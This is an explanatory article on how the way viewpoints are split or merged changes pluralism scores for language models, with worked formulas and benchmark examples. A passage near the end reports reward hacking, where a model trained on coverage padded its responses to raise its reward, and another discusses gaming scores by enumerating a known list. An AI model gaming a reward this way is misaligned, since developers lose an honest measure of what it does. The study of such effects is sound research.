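# How Splitting and Merging Viewpoints Changes Pluralism Scores for AI Systems

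## What pluralism scores measure and why they need a list of viewpoints

A pluralism score measures how well an AI system represents the different views people hold on a contested question. Researchers compute these scores mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and mainly on political and moral questions with no single correct answer. Some scores count how many viewpoints appear in one answer. Others compare the spread of a system's answers over many runs with the spread of opinion in a population. Almost all of them need a viewpoint list, a set of distinct positions that the scorer treats as the full range of views on the question. Somebody has to draw up that list, and the same answer can score well on one list and badly on another.

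Gun policy gives a small example. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked a sample of Americans whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and sorted the participants into six viewpoints. They then describe an AI answer that reflects only two of the six: the view that stricter laws would reduce violence, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed view, which about 5% held, that accepts some regulation but affirms the right to bear arms. Two out of six is a score of 0.33. (That is a good result by the standards of the study. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.33 on this question and the other seven models all scored zero.)

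An earlier pilot study by the same researchers used a simpler list, from which participants picked one of three predefined stances: liberal, conservative or neutral. If the stricter-laws view goes under "liberal" and the mixed view under "neutral", the answer covers two of the three positions and scores 0.67. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not compute this score, and it assumes that people in the two broader groups would still feel represented. Both lists are reasonable, but switching to the simpler one doubles the score for the same answer.

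### Three kinds of pluralism

The vocabulary comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), whose *Position* separates three things people may want from a pluralistic system. Overton pluralism means that a single response presents all reasonable answers to a question, either side by side or combined in one text. (The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.) Steerable pluralism means that when someone tells the system to adopt a perspective, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value, its answers follow from that perspective. Distributional pluralism means that the system gives each answer about as often as members of a given population do.

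Wu and Bodhwani's survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (October 2026) illustrates all three kinds of pluralism with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The possible positions are to expand broadly, to expand with exemptions, and to keep current access. For Overton pluralism, a tester checks which of these positions the response includes. For steerable pluralism, the tester tells the system to prioritize access for people with limited mobility and checks that it reasons coherently from that priority. For distributional pluralism, if 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, the system's answers over many runs should fall in roughly those proportions.

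A system can gain on one of these while losing on another. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models before and after the extra training that makes them helpful and safe, and in almost every case the trained version matched human survey answers less closely. For Google's Gemma 7B and US respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity arises because trained models put into one long response the information that they would have spread over several before the extra training. If they are right, a trained model may have become less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic at the same time.

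Sorensen and colleagues define the Overton window of a question as the set of all its reasonable answers. They distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, which can be conclusively verified or which the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add their own restrictions, for example for safety.

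This definition assumes that answers can be counted, but it gives no rule for telling two answers apart. For example, it doesn't settle whether "require background checks and a waiting period" is a different answer from "require background checks" or a version of the same one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, clustering the replies by similarity of meaning, and then polling to drop the answers with too little support. But similarity comes in degrees, so any clustering procedure needs a cutoff. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the Overton window is hard to determine in practice and ask researchers to justify their design decisions.

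How viewpoints are divided also affects which ones count as reasonable. If a pollster keeps only the answers that at least 5% of people support, a position with 12% support passes. If the pollster splits that position into three narrower versions with 4% support each, none of them passes, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### From definitions to formulas

Poole-Dayan and colleagues turned the Overton definition into a fraction, the number of covered viewpoints divided by the number of all viewpoints on the list. This is the coverage score:

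$$\text{Coverage}(M,x)=\frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y\in W(x)}\mathbf{1}\{y\in M(x)\}$$

Here $M$ is the AI system, $x$ is the question and $M(x)$ is the system's response. $W(x)$ is the list of viewpoints, $|W(x)|$ is the number of viewpoints on it, and $y$ stands for each viewpoint in turn. The term $\mathbf{1}\{y\in M(x)\}$ equals 1 if the response represents viewpoint $y$ and 0 if it does not, which has to be decided separately. In OvertonBench, the team's benchmark, a viewpoint counts as covered when the people in that viewpoint's group rate the response at least 4 out of 5 on average for how well it represents their view.

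Each viewpoint counts equally, so the longer the list, the less each one adds to the score. On the political questions in OvertonBench, the lists run from 3 viewpoints (trans rights) to 19 (firing government workers). Covering one more viewpoint adds 0.33 on trans rights but about 0.05 on firing government workers.

Equal counting can look odd when a question has a long tail of rare views, and for that reason the team also reports weighted coverage, in which each viewpoint counts in proportion to the people who hold it:

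$$\text{Coverage}_w(M,x)=\sum_{y\in W(x)}p_y\,\mathbf{1}\{y\in M(x)\}$$

The new symbol $p_y$ is the share of people who hold viewpoint $y$, and the shares add up to 1. The answer on gun policy that scored 0.33 has a weighted coverage of 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. Weighting can greatly change how two systems compare. On a question about carbon emissions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found groups of 49, 3 and 8 people. The answer from o4-mini represented only the 49 who wanted strict rules, while the answer from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick represented only the 3 who wanted regulation balanced against its economic cost. Each answer covered one of the three viewpoints, so both scored 0.33 without weights. With weights, o4-mini scored 49/60, or 0.82, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 3/60, or 0.05.

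A system could push up either score by stating every view it can generate, including ones that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of a system's stated views that people actually hold:

$$\text{Validity}(M,x)=\frac{|S(x)\cap W(x)|}{|S(x)|}$$

$S(x)$ is the set of views the system states in answer to question $x$, and $S(x)\cap W(x)$ is the subset that matches the list of views people support. Suppose a system states four views and people hold three of them. Its validity is 3/4. If two of those three are rewordings of each other, the system has stated only three views, of which people hold two, and its validity falls to 2/3. So validity depends on how the scorer divides the system's output into views, as well as on how the scorer divides human opinion. Wu and Bodhwani note that both fractions assume some procedure for matching the system's views to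 people's views, and in open-ended text that means matching by meaning.

*DOCKET* (2026) compares AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments from real people. It uses the same two fractions, calling coverage "recall" and validity "precision", and scores content, framing and style separately. To match content, software finds the three human claims closest to each AI claim, and a language model judges each pair. In one illustration, twelve human comments yielded about 80 distinct framings, which a language model grouped into 13. A recall of one half would mean covering about 40 framings on the long list, but only 6 or 7 on the short one.

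A distribution score has a different shape, because it compares proportions:

$$\text{Distribution score}(M,x)=D\big(P_M(\cdot\mid x),\,P_H(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$P_M(y\mid x)$ is the proportion of the system's answers to question $x$ that fall into category $y$, and $P_H(y\mid x)$ is the proportion of people in the reference population whose answers do. The dot stands for all the categories. $D$ is a measure of the difference between two sets of proportions, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and equals 0 when they are identical, so a lower number is better here. The set of categories is the viewpoint list. A multiple-choice survey supplies the categories, but Sorensen and colleagues point out that for many open-ended questions it is unclear whether any data on response frequencies exist.

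### What a list divides

A list of viewpoints can divide people, positions, statements or reasons. OvertonBench divides people, so a viewpoint is in effect a group of participants who vote alike on each other's statements. A list can instead divide positions, meaning the things a person might think the government should do, regardless of who thinks them. Statements differ from positions because many sentences can express the same position. The benchmark *PERSPECTRA* (2026) expands each opinion from the debate site Kialo into several naturally worded variants, and the language models tested on it tended to overestimate how many viewpoints were present. People can also hold the same position for different reasons. Two people may both want stricter gun laws, one to prevent homicides and the other to prevent suicides, and a list of positions will count them as one viewpoint. Wu and Bodhwani warn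 that a system can match how often people give each answer without having recovered why they give it.

Dividing people into groups can change a system's score even when the list of positions stays the same. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two options, A and B, and two equally large groups. In the first group 80% choose A, and in the second 20% do. A system that reverses these percentages, giving 20% for the first group and 80% for the second, still reproduces the overall 50–50 split. It scores perfectly on the whole population, but within each group it assigns 60% of the answers to the wrong option.

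Most of the formulas work best when the division is a partition, meaning that its groups do not overlap and leave nothing out. One partition is finer than another if it can be made by only splitting the other's groups, and coarser if it can be made by only merging them. If participants are sorted into liberal, conservative and neutral, dividing the liberals into those who would ban certain weapons and those who would only tighten background checks makes the partition finer, and merging them again makes it coarser. A partition with more groups is not necessarily finer. Sorting people by how strict they think gun laws should be and sorting them by whether they think Washington or the states should write the laws gives two partitions that cut across each other, so neither is finer. The same may be true of the six viewpoints and three stances in the gun example. The six came from votes and the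 three from a multiple-choice question, so one voting group could well contain people from two stances.

Partitions are convenient because the shares add up to 1. If the groups overlap, some people count twice, and Wu and Bodhwani caution that simply averaging over the groups no longer recovers the population's answers. Real viewpoints do overlap. OvertonBench places every participant in exactly one group, yet participants approved on average 49% of the statements from outside their own group, compared with 85% of those from inside it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the method may be separating similar views with nuanced differences. That seems plausible, but it also means that people can share many beliefs with those in other groups, even when each person is assigned to only one.

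Sentences cause the same trouble when they express two positions at once, as in "Owning a gun is a right, but every buyer should pass a background check." Poole-Dayan's team began with software that tests whether one text implies another, and dropped it partly because it could not handle sentences with several claims. The claim-extraction instructions in *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinion diversity in simulations with language models, require the model to split such sentences. Splitting makes the claims easier to count, but a person who holds the compromise may not accept either half alone. Once a scorer splits every sentence of this kind, it counts the two halves as separate viewpoints and no longer counts the mixed view on gun policy.

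Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) conclude in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that it is a mistake to rely on a list of viewpoints. They object that Overton pluralism "treats plurality as a problem of listing", although lists go out of date as new views emerge and it is unclear who decides which views are reasonable. They would have systems answer from social roles instead. In healthcare, for example, a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate have different obligations and recognize different justifications. This would probably give richer answers than listing opinions without saying who holds them, but it still requires a list, because someone has to decide which roles there are and whether, say, nurses and surgeons share one. Their proposed criteria for evaluating such systems also include perspective coverage.

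Researchers write the list of viewpoints in advance or build it from votes or text. The pilot's three stances were written in advance, and OvertonBench's groups come from votes. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada and colleagues, 2026) works from text, breaking people's free-form responses into "atomic, non-overlapping claims" and checking how well a model's output covers them. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Majer and colleagues, 2026) also works from text, clustering the aspects that sentences in book reviews touch on. With any of these methods, researchers still have to decide how fine the list should be. Poole-Dayan later called the pilot's three stances very coarse and wanted groups fine enough to capture real minority views, but not so fine that majority views would split into many pieces and dominate the score.

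## How splitting and merging change a coverage score

In the gun-control example, o4-mini covered two of the six viewpoints, including the one that 61% of participants held, for a coverage of 0.33 and a weighted coverage of 0.66. Suppose a scorer changes only the list of viewpoints. The scorer merges the four uncovered viewpoints into a single entry called "other views" and splits the majority view into three entries, for people who want to ban certain weapons, people who want tighter background checks and people who want waiting periods. If the response represents all three groups, all three entries count as covered.

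| Change to the list | Viewpoints covered | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Merge the four uncovered viewpoints into one | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Split the majority view into three covered ones | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Split each uncovered viewpoint in two | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Merge the two covered viewpoints into one | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

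The highest of these scores is more than three times the lowest, though the text and the people are the same. Weighted coverage does not change, because the parts of a 61% group still add up to 61%.

### The general rule

Let $n$ be the number of viewpoints on the list and $c$ the number that the response covers. Splitting one covered viewpoint into $m$ parts, all of them still covered, adds $m-1$ to both numbers:

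$$\frac{c}{n}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{c+m-1}{n+m-1}$$

Splitting one uncovered viewpoint into $m$ uncovered parts adds $m-1$ only to the bottom:

$$\frac{c}{n}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{c}{n+m-1}$$

Splitting a covered viewpoint raises the score unless it is already 1, and splitting an uncovered one lowers it unless it is already 0. As $m$ grows, the score approaches 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Merging applies the same formulas in reverse, so merging covered viewpoints lowers the score and merging uncovered ones raises it.

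A response will often represent only some of the parts. If $j$ of the $m$ parts of a covered viewpoint stay covered, the new score is $(c-1+j)/(n+m-1)$. This is higher than the old score only if $(j-1)/(m-1)$ is greater than $c/n$. On gun control, o4-mini's $c/n$ is 1/3, so splitting the majority view in three would still raise its score to 3/8, or 0.375, if two of the parts stayed covered. If only one did, the score would drop to 2/8.

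A scorer who could group people freely could produce almost any coverage score. About 60 people answered each OvertonBench question, so roughly 40 of them were in the two groups that o4-mini covered and 20 were not. If everyone in the covered groups felt represented and nobody else did, the scorer could merge the 40 into one group and list the other 20 singly, for a coverage of 1/21, or 0.05. Listing the 40 singly and merging the 20 would give 40/41, or 0.98. Both groupings ignore which people agree with each other, so no sensible researcher would use either. But the coverage formula allows both, so any limit has to come from the method that forms the groups.

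### How a split can reverse a ranking

Splitting a viewpoint can change how systems rank, because it can raise one system's score while lowering another's. Suppose a list has two viewpoints, L and R. System A covers only L and system B covers only R, so each scores 1/2. If the scorer splits L into two parts that A covers, A scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3. If the scorer instead splits R into two parts that B covers, the scores are reversed. In general, if L is split into $a$ parts that A covers and R into $b$ parts that B covers, A scores $a/(a+b)$ and B scores $b/(a+b)$, so the system whose viewpoint has more entries on the list scores higher.

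The carbon-emissions question in OvertonBench is a close example. On the project page by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, o4-mini covers only the group of 49 and Llama 4 Maverick covers only the group of 3, so both score 1/3. Splitting the 49 into two groups that both still feel represented would put o4-mini ahead, 2/4 to 1/4. Splitting the 3 in the same way instead would put Llama 4 Maverick ahead by the same margin. Either way, the weighted scores would stay at 0.82 for o4-mini and 0.05 for Llama 4 Maverick.

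For the climate question, the published paper by Poole-Dayan and colleagues reports four groups instead of three, a coverage of 0.25 for each system, and weighted scores of 0.803 and 0.049. Those weighted scores equal 49/61 and 3/61, so the fourth group is probably a single extra participant. That one person would have cut each system's coverage by a quarter, from 1/3 to 1/4, while hardly changing weighted coverage. Neither system covered the fourth group. If one had, its coverage would have been twice the other's.

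OvertonBench averages scores over 60 questions, so a regrouping that opens a gap of 0.25 between two systems on one question changes the difference between their averages by only about 0.004. But the averages are close together. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.433 and the next system, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.407, so seven such regroupings, all in Llama's favor, would be enough to swap them. A change in the grouping method could easily affect that many questions, because researchers apply the same method to every question.

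Weighted coverage avoids these reversals, at least when the parts of a viewpoint keep its status. The drawback is that a system can do very well on it by serving only the majority, as o4-mini did on carbon emissions, which is not what Overton pluralism asks for. (A scorer could also keep equal counting and let near-identical viewpoints share a single unit of weight.)

### When the group's average decides

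The table is based on the assumption that the parts of a covered viewpoint are covered too. That depends on how the scorer decides whether a response represents a group. In their formal definition, Poole-Dayan and colleagues require that a majority of the people who hold a viewpoint feel represented. In the benchmark, they use the mean rating, with a threshold of 4. Both methods count the whole group as covered or not covered, even if some members feel differently, so regrouping people can change weighted coverage as well.

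Suppose ten people rate a response 5 and ten rate it 2. As a single group, their mean is 3.5, so the group is uncovered and weighted coverage is 0. If they are split by rating, one group of ten is covered and the other isn't, so weighted coverage is 0.5. Suppose instead that fifteen people rate the response 5 and five rate it 2. As a single group, their mean is 4.25 and weighted coverage is 1. If they are split by rating, weighted coverage is 0.75. Splitting therefore raises the weighted score in the first case and lowers it in the second, although nobody's rating has changed.

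If a share $q$ of the group gives a 5 and everyone else gives a 2, the mean is $5q+2(1-q)$, which reaches 4 when $q$ is 2/3. With 5s and 1s, the share giving a 5 has to be 3/4. With 5s and 3s, half is enough. Requiring a mean of 4 is therefore different from requiring a simple majority. If eleven people give a 5 and nine give a 2, a majority feel represented, but the mean is 3.65, so the group is not covered.

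There are limits to how far regrouping can go, and they follow from how averages work. Let two groups have $s_1$ and $s_2$ members and mean ratings $r_1$ and $r_2$. The mean of the merged group is

$$\bar r=\frac{s_1r_1+s_2r_2}{s_1+s_2}$$

This always lies between $r_1$ and $r_2$. If both means are at least 4, the merged mean is at least 4, so merging covered groups gives a covered group. If both are below 4, the merged mean is below 4, so merging uncovered groups gives an uncovered group. The same holds for any number of groups, because a scorer can merge them two at a time. Only a merger of covered with uncovered groups can go either way. If group 1 is covered and group 2 is not, the merged group is covered exactly when

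$$s_1(r_1-4)\;\ge\;s_2(4-r_2)$$

The left side is the first group's total surplus over the threshold, and the right side is the second group's total shortfall. A small group with very low ratings can therefore outweigh a large group that is barely satisfied. For example, if the 49 people who wanted strict carbon rules rated o4-mini 4.3 on average and the 8 who opposed regulation rated it 2 (both ratings are invented), the surplus would be 14.7 and the shortfall 16. The merged group of 57 would be uncovered, and o4-mini's weighted coverage would drop from 0.82 to 0.

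When a covered group is split, at least one part must be covered, because if every part averaged below 4, the whole group would too. By the same reasoning, splitting an uncovered group leaves at least one part uncovered. Splitting a viewpoint into $m$ parts therefore never reduces the number of covered viewpoints and can add at most $m-1$ to it. The new score lies between $c/(n+m-1)$ and $(c+m-1)/(n+m-1)$, whether or not the original viewpoint was covered.

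The two rows with mergers in the gun-control table therefore follow from the published results, because merging the four uncovered groups must produce an uncovered group and merging the two covered groups must produce a covered one. The two rows with splits are less certain because they depend on ratings inside the groups. If each of the four uncovered groups were split in two, as many as four of the halves could be covered. The score would then be 6/10 instead of 2/10, and weighted coverage would rise too.

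Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested a related choice by lowering the threshold from 4 to 3.9, 3.8, 3.7 and 3.6. The top three systems stayed the same. Across all eight systems, the median correlation with the original ranking was 0.64 for coverage and 0.71 for weighted coverage, where 1 means an identical order. A correlation of 0.64 corresponds to about five of the 28 pairs switching order. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call the ranking highly robust, which seems fair for the top three systems but a bit generous for the rest. The test kept the groups fixed, so it doesn't show how different groups would affect the ranking.

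### From one person per group to one group in all

At one extreme, every participant is a separate group. Each group's mean is one person's rating, so coverage is the share of participants who rated the response 4 or 5. Weighted coverage is the same, since all the groups are the same size. At the other extreme, everyone is in one group, and both scores are 1 if the overall mean is at least 4 and 0 if it isn't. In the example with ten 5s and ten 2s, both scores are 0.5 with separate groups and 0 with a single group. With fifteen 5s and five 2s, they are 0.75 with separate groups and 1 with a single group.

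Neither extreme measures pluralism well. If every person counts as a separate group, the score is a head count that doesn't reflect who agrees with whom. A response that pleases 75% of people scores 0.75 whether the other 25% share one neglected position or hold a dozen different ones. Merging everyone into a single group hides all disagreement.

In between, group size matters even if the groups are unrelated to people's opinions. Suppose half of a large population rates a response 5, the other half rates it 2, and a scorer forms groups at random. With one person per group, half the groups are covered. With pairs, a group is covered only if both members gave a 5, which happens about a quarter of the time. A group of twenty needs at least fourteen 5s, and only about 6% of groups would have that many. The averages of larger groups stay closer to the population's mean of 3.5, which is below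 the threshold of 4, so fewer pass. If the population's mean were above 4, large groups would nearly always pass.

Real groups aren't random, but some are very small. The settings that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried for their grouping software included a minimum group size of one. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1 covered four of nine groups, which together held 6.6% of participants. About 60 people answered, so these four groups must have had one member each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 covered three groups, which together held 41% of participants, or about 25 people. DeepSeek R1 therefore had the higher coverage, 0.44 against 0.33, even though it represented far fewer people. It is hard to tell from the four people's votes whether they held distinct views that each deserve an entry. With a minimum group size of five, they would have had to join other groups or drop out of the score.

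### Why longer lists tend to give lower scores

A response has room for a limited number of viewpoints. If that limit is $b$, its coverage of a longer list of $n$ viewpoints cannot exceed $b/n$. For example, a response with room for four viewpoints can score 1 on a list of three or four, but at most 0.5 on a list of eight and about 0.21 on a list of nineteen.

The weaker systems tested in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) seem to have expressed roughly the same number of perspectives on lists of five and ten, so their scores fell on the longer lists. Each test question comes with a list of between 5 and more than 10 perspectives, which a language model wrote and people then reviewed. Software estimates the probability that the system's output expresses each perspective, and the score is the average. Qwen3-8B, a small model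 from Alibaba, scored 31.0% on lists of five and 16.5% on lists of ten when the prompt didn't ask for several viewpoints. If those averages stand for shares of the list, the model expressed about 1.6 perspectives in both cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, when explicitly asked for several viewpoints, went from 44.8% to 34.6%. By the same calculation, it expressed more perspectives on the longer lists, about 3.5 compared with 2.2, but not enough to keep its score from falling. However, the short and long lists belong to different questions, and those with long lists may be harder for other reasons. Scores also stopped falling on lists of more than ten.

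In OvertonBench the link is weaker. The correlation between the number of groups and coverage is −0.17 across all systems, ranging from −0.045 for DeepSeek R1 to −0.285 for DeepSeek V3. Systems generally scored lower on the 15 political questions, which average 9.6 groups, than on the other 45, which average 7.1. But there are large exceptions. o4-mini covered 12 of the 17 groups on defunding the police, while half of the eight systems covered none of the three groups on trans rights. The link is probably weaker because one passage can satisfy several groups at once, particularly when a long list comes from splitting people who agree on a lot. A long list is harder to cover when each entry needs its own sentence.

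The length of the list also depends on what kind of item it contains. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) scores AI-written book reviews both by the aspects of a book they touch on and by whole perspectives, which *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* describes as combinations of aspects within a review. Google's Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the aspect groups when the researchers asked it to write as different people, but coverage of perspectives was considerably lower for every model. This is unsurprising, because four aspects can form 15 different combinations, so four reviews that each discuss a different aspect would cover every aspect but only 4 of the 15 combinations. The researchers compare the models with human samples of equal size, which at least stops a system from looking more pluralistic than people merely because it has written more.

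### How a known list invites enumeration

A developer who knows the list can train a system to go through it entry by entry, which is to some extent what Overton pluralism requires. But the score also depends on how someone happened to divide the reasonable answers. Suppose the list has three entries for different gun restrictions and one for gun rights, and a response has room for three. A response that names all three restrictions and leaves out gun rights scores 3/4. If the list merged the restrictions into one entry, the same response would score only 1/2, and the developer would have a reason to use some of the space for gun rights.

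Wu and Bodhwani's validity measure doesn't detect a system that recites the scorer's own list. Every view the system states is on that list, so its validity is 1, the highest score.

Fu and colleagues train a model on coverage. For each question, they sample several responses from the model, score them, and adjust the model towards those that score above the batch average. The main part of the score is the share of the reference perspectives that the response matches. To make matching easier, they teach the model to list perspectives, one per line, before writing a summary. Only the list earns credit for coverage. Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on test questions from the same dataset from 21.0% to 47.2%. GPT-5.4 with its explicit request scored 39.2%.

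Part of that gain carried over to another list. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, with a language model as judge, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, against 0.337 for the untrained model with an explicit request for several viewpoints. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441. A smaller trained model, Qwen2.5-3B, also beat GPT-5.4 on the home dataset, by 46.7% to 39.2%, but scored clearly lower on OvertonBench, at 0.359. The two tests measure different things, so the sizes of the gaps aren't comparable. Still, the change in order suggests that the models learned both something general about presenting several views and something specific to the lists they trained on.

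When Fu and colleagues rewarded coverage and format but not distinctness, the responses kept getting longer after about 20 training steps. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward without doing what they wanted. Adding a reward for the share of stated perspectives that were distinct stopped the growth. Surprisingly, the longer responses didn't score higher on the final test (53.9% against 54.6% on lists of five). But weighting distinctness as heavily as coverage lowered the score to 43.7%. The distinctness reward also needs its own cutoff for when two stated perspectives count as the same, so developers again have to decide where to split.

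Their matching rule also changes the effect of splitting, because each sentence can match only one entry and each entry only one sentence. If a scorer splits a covered entry into two near-duplicates, a sentence that expresses both gets credit for one, and the score falls from $c/n$ to $c/(n+1)$ instead of rising. The response can recover only by restating the position in different words. Near-duplicates were common in the original dataset. Only 48% of the samples were free of redundant perspectives before the team cleaned it, compared with 91% afterwards. On the uncleaned lists, this rule would have rewarded the model for repeating itself.

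OvertonBench is probably harder to game by listing many viewpoints, because people have to feel that the response mostly represents them, and one line in a long list may not be enough. That protection is weaker during development. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that developers train many versions of a model, use a language model to predict the ratings, keep the four to six best versions and repeat, with human raters only at the end. In their test, the language model's predictions gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.329, well above the 0.226 from human raters. A developer who selects on predicted scores for several rounds could end up with whatever style of answer the language model overrates, which might include bare lists of viewpoints.

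## How the choice of categories changes a distribution score

Splitting or merging viewpoints can raise or lower a coverage score, depending on which ones the scorer changes. Distribution scores are more predictable. With the most common measures, merging categories either makes a system look closer to the population or leaves the score unchanged, and splitting them has the opposite effect or none. A popular measure for ordered answers, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", is an exception.

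### The measures

Total variation distance adds up the differences between two sets of proportions and halves the total:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}|P_i-Q_i|$$

$P_i$ is the share of people in category $i$, $Q_i$ is the share of the system's answers in it, and $K$ is the number of categories. If 50% of people and 80% of the system's answers favor a policy and the rest oppose it, the total variation distance is 0.3. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of how well language models simulate opinion, gives an equivalent definition: the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. One large gap is therefore enough to show a poor match. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave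 "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. The distance is therefore at least about 0.40 for the United States and 0.82 for Russia.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both distributions with their average, $M=(P+Q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to draw an answer from the population or from the system, and shows you the answer but not the coin. JSD is the average amount of information, in bits, that the answer gives you about its source. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no category. For the 50/50 population and the 80/20 system, it is 0.07 bits. Papers often report its square root instead, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which here is 0.27. JSD can stand for either, so *Reward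 Model Perspectives* (2025) distinguishes them in a footnote.

Neither measure uses the order of the categories. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, explain why that can matter. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Both have a total variation distance of 1, although the first is much closer. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is the least total movement along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. With equally spaced options, and divided by the length of the scale, it is

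$$W(P,Q)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\Big|\sum_{j=1}^{i}(P_j-Q_j)\Big|$$

A scale with $K$ options has $K-1$ boundaries between neighboring options. For each boundary, the formula finds the gap between the share of people and the share of the system's answers on one side. It then averages these gaps. The model that answers "a fair amount" has a distance of 1/3, and the one that answers "not at all" has a distance of 1.

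Entropy describes a single distribution rather than comparing two:

$$H(P)=-\sum_i P_i\log_2 P_i$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when every answer falls in one category and $\log_2 K$ when the answers are spread evenly over $K$ categories. The effective number of viewpoints is $2^{H}$. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reproduces a survey question on federal spending for education. Of those asked, 53.8% called an increase a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% thought it should not be done. The entropy is 1.49 bits and the effective number is 2.8, so the four answers have about as much variety as 2.8 equally common ones. A system that picks options at random would have an effective number of 4, so a high value doesn't mean that a system's answers match the survey.

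### Why merging can only narrow the gap

Suppose people and a model's answers both split evenly for and against stricter gun laws, and each side has two common reasons. People are spread evenly over all four combinations of side and reason, but the model gives only the first reason on each side.

| Categories | People (%) | Model (%) | Total variation | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, against | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 0 | 0 |
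| Two reasons on each side | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50, 0, 50, 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 bits |

On the shorter list the match is perfect. On the longer one, half of the model's answers would have to move to another category. (JSD also equals the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two entropies. Here that is 1.81 minus 1.5.)

Total variation can't rise when two categories merge, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The model gives the first reason for stricter laws 25 points too often and the second 25 points too rarely, so the sum for the whole side is exactly right. If the model gave both reasons too often, nothing would cancel and the distance would stay the same. In symbols, this is the triangle inequality:

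$$|(P_1+P_2)-(Q_1+Q_2)|\le|P_1-Q_1|+|P_2-Q_2|$$

Merging categories never raises JSD, which measures how much an answer's category reveals about the source picked by the coin toss. Someone who learns only that an answer was "for" can't guess its source better than someone who also learns the reason given for it. JSD stays the same only when the model over- or underuses the merged categories by the same factor.

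The same argument applies to related measures, including Kullback-Leibler divergence, Hellinger distance and chi-squared divergence. These measures can still rank systems differently on a fixed list of categories. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human security experts and got a markedly different ranking under chi-squared divergence than under JSD, because chi-squared divergence heavily penalizes errors in rare categories.

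A bad score on a coarse list is therefore more informative than a good one. If a system's distance from the population is 0.4 on "for" and "against", splitting those categories cannot reduce it. If the distance is 0, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1 after splitting. It would be 1 if the system gave only reasons that nobody in the population holds.

However, some of the increase from splitting can be noise. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that answers from 15 respondents give a less stable distribution than answers from 350. Even if a system matches the true population exactly, and opinion is spread evenly over the categories, comparing it with 15 randomly chosen people will give an average total variation distance of about 0.10 on two categories, 0.18 on four and 0.32 on ten. With 350 people, the averages are about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. A researcher who splits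 a list finely needs a larger sample, or at least an estimate of how far two human samples of the size used would differ.

### What merging does to entropy

Entropy follows an exact rule when categories merge:

$$H_{\text{fine}}=H_{\text{coarse}}+\sum_g P_g H_g$$

$P_g$ is the share of answers in merged group $g$, and $H_g$ is the entropy of the original categories inside that group. The entropy on the fine list equals the entropy on the coarse list plus the average entropy within groups. In the gun-law example, the population has 1 bit from the choice of side and 1 bit from the choice of reason, so its entropy is 2 bits and its effective number of viewpoints is 4. The model has 1 bit from the side and none from the reason, so its effective number is 2. The population and the model both have an effective number of 2 on the coarse list.

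The last term can't be negative, so entropy never falls when a category is split or rises when categories are merged. Merging the two highest priorities in the education question, for example, would lower the effective number from 2.8 to 1.6. An effective number of viewpoints therefore means little without the list of categories used to calculate it, and if two questions use different lists, the difference between their effective numbers mostly reflects the lists.

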